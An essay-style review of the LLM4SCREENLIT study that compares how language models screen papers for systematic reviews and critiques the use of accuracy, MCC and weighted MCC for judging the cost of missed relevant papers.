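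*LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) begins with a study of 18 language models. The study's summary reported how many papers each model had classified correctly. In the study's physiotherapy review, only 172 of about 4,500 papers were relevant. A model that rejected all the papers it classified was 96.2 per cent accurate, more accurate than models that found some of the relevant ones. Across three reviews, 46 of the 54 results missed more than half of the relevant papers.

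The journal version (2026) examines 29 such studies. Of these, 22 reported recall and 17 accuracy, but only four reported balanced accuracy and three MCC. Only seven gave all four counts, which readers could use to calculate other scores. Five claimed to save work, but none of them quantified the harm from missed papers. The sample came from two earlier reviews and the researchers' own informal searches, so these proportions may not be typical.

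Madeyski and colleagues criticize accuracy, precision, specificity, F1 and PABAK, an agreement score that is just accuracy rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They also call recall biased on unbalanced data, which is misleading because recall doesn't depend on the class mix. They still treat recall as essential, and rightly so.

They prefer MCC, but it cannot count a miss as worse than a false alarm. In the physiotherapy review, one model found 82 relevant papers with 281 false alarms, and another found 47 with 82 false alarms. Both had an MCC of 0.29 and an F1 of 0.31. Madeyski and colleagues therefore propose a weighted MCC, which counts each relevant paper w times and then applies the usual formula. With w set to 10, the first model scores 0.48 and the second 0.40.

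Their most striking example is a software engineering review with 515 relevant papers and 9,180 irrelevant ones. The table adds F1 and balanced accuracy, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Relevant papers found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | MCC | Weighted MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 189 | 213 | **94.4%** | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
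| GPT-4.1 mini | 289 | 331 | 94.3% | **0.51** | **0.48** | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 485 | 1,743 | 81.7% | 0.35 | 0.40 | **0.72** | **0.88** |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 505 | 7,598 | 21.5% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Keep everything | 515 | 9,180 | 5.3% | 0.10 | undefined | undefined | 0.50 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the best accuracy but misses 63 per cent of the relevant papers. GPT-4.1 mini has the best MCC and F1, and misses 44 per cent. GPT-4o has the best weighted MCC and misses 6 per cent, but leaves people 2,228 papers to read instead of 620. These models are now old, and newer ones may miss few papers without leaving people so many to read.

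MCC and weighted MCC ranked different models first in 12 of the 22 software engineering reviews for which Madeyski and colleagues could compare them. Where they differed, the model ranked first by weighted MCC always had higher recall.

GPT-4o also scores highest on balanced accuracy. As with the tornado forecasts, the class mix determines how much a miss counts, and here one miss counts as much as 17.8 false alarms. A model with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.048 would have the same balanced accuracy as GPT-4o on this review, but it would miss 73 more relevant papers and give the reviewers about 1,300 fewer irrelevant ones to read. If only 1 per cent of the papers were relevant, a miss would count as much as 99 false alarms, even if the reviewers' time and the value of a paper were the same.

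### Choosing the cost of a missed paper

Researchers can choose the weight in weighted MCC, but a weight of 5 does not make a miss count as much as five false alarms. GPT-4o finds 196 more relevant papers than GPT-4.1 mini and raises 1,412 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is worse than 7.2 false alarms. Yet GPT-4o scores higher on weighted MCC from a weight of about 3.3. At a weight of 5, it scores 0.65 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.61. But if a miss were as bad as five false alarms, GPT-4o's errors would be equivalent to 1,893 false alarms and GPT-4.1 mini's to 1,461.

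Madeyski and colleagues found that the median weight at which the preferred model changed was 2.7 across the 12 reviews. They conclude that treating a miss as being as bad as three false alarms is enough to change the choice in most of the reviews. That doesn't follow, because the weight overstates how much a miss counts here. They noticed a mismatch between weighted MCC and cost in another example, but defended the score on the grounds that it gives credit for correctly excluded papers. In a fixed set of papers, though, each extra correct exclusion means one fewer false alarm, which is already included in the cost. Adding up the costs directly is simpler and avoids the problem.

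Someone still has to decide how much weight to give a missed study. Madeyski and colleagues use 10 by default but say they have "no independent rationale" for it. One of the studies they examined used 30. They suggest asking the people who commissioned the review or, if there is nobody to ask, testing whether the ranking changes over a range of weights. Using a single weight is also a simplification, because missing a badly flawed study does less harm than missing a rigorous one.

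The right weight for a miss also depends on what counts as one. Madeyski and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT, judging from titles and abstracts, wrongly rejected 16 papers in one software engineering review and 35 in another. Only 2 and 4 of these still counted as losses after the full-text stage, presumably because the human reviewers rejected most of the others once they had read them. If only one miss in eight loses the review a study, treating each miss as equal to 10 unnecessary readings implies that a lost study is equal to about 80.

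Some researchers require a minimum recall, often 95 per cent, instead of deciding how many false alarms they would accept to find one more relevant paper. In the review with 515 relevant papers, that means finding at least 490. GPT-4o found 485 and would fail. GPT-4.1 nano found 20 more and would pass, but people would have to read 8,103 of the 9,695 papers, nearly 5,900 more than with GPT-4o. A team that insisted on 95 per cent would in effect be accepting 293 extra false alarms for each of those 20 papers, probably without meaning to.
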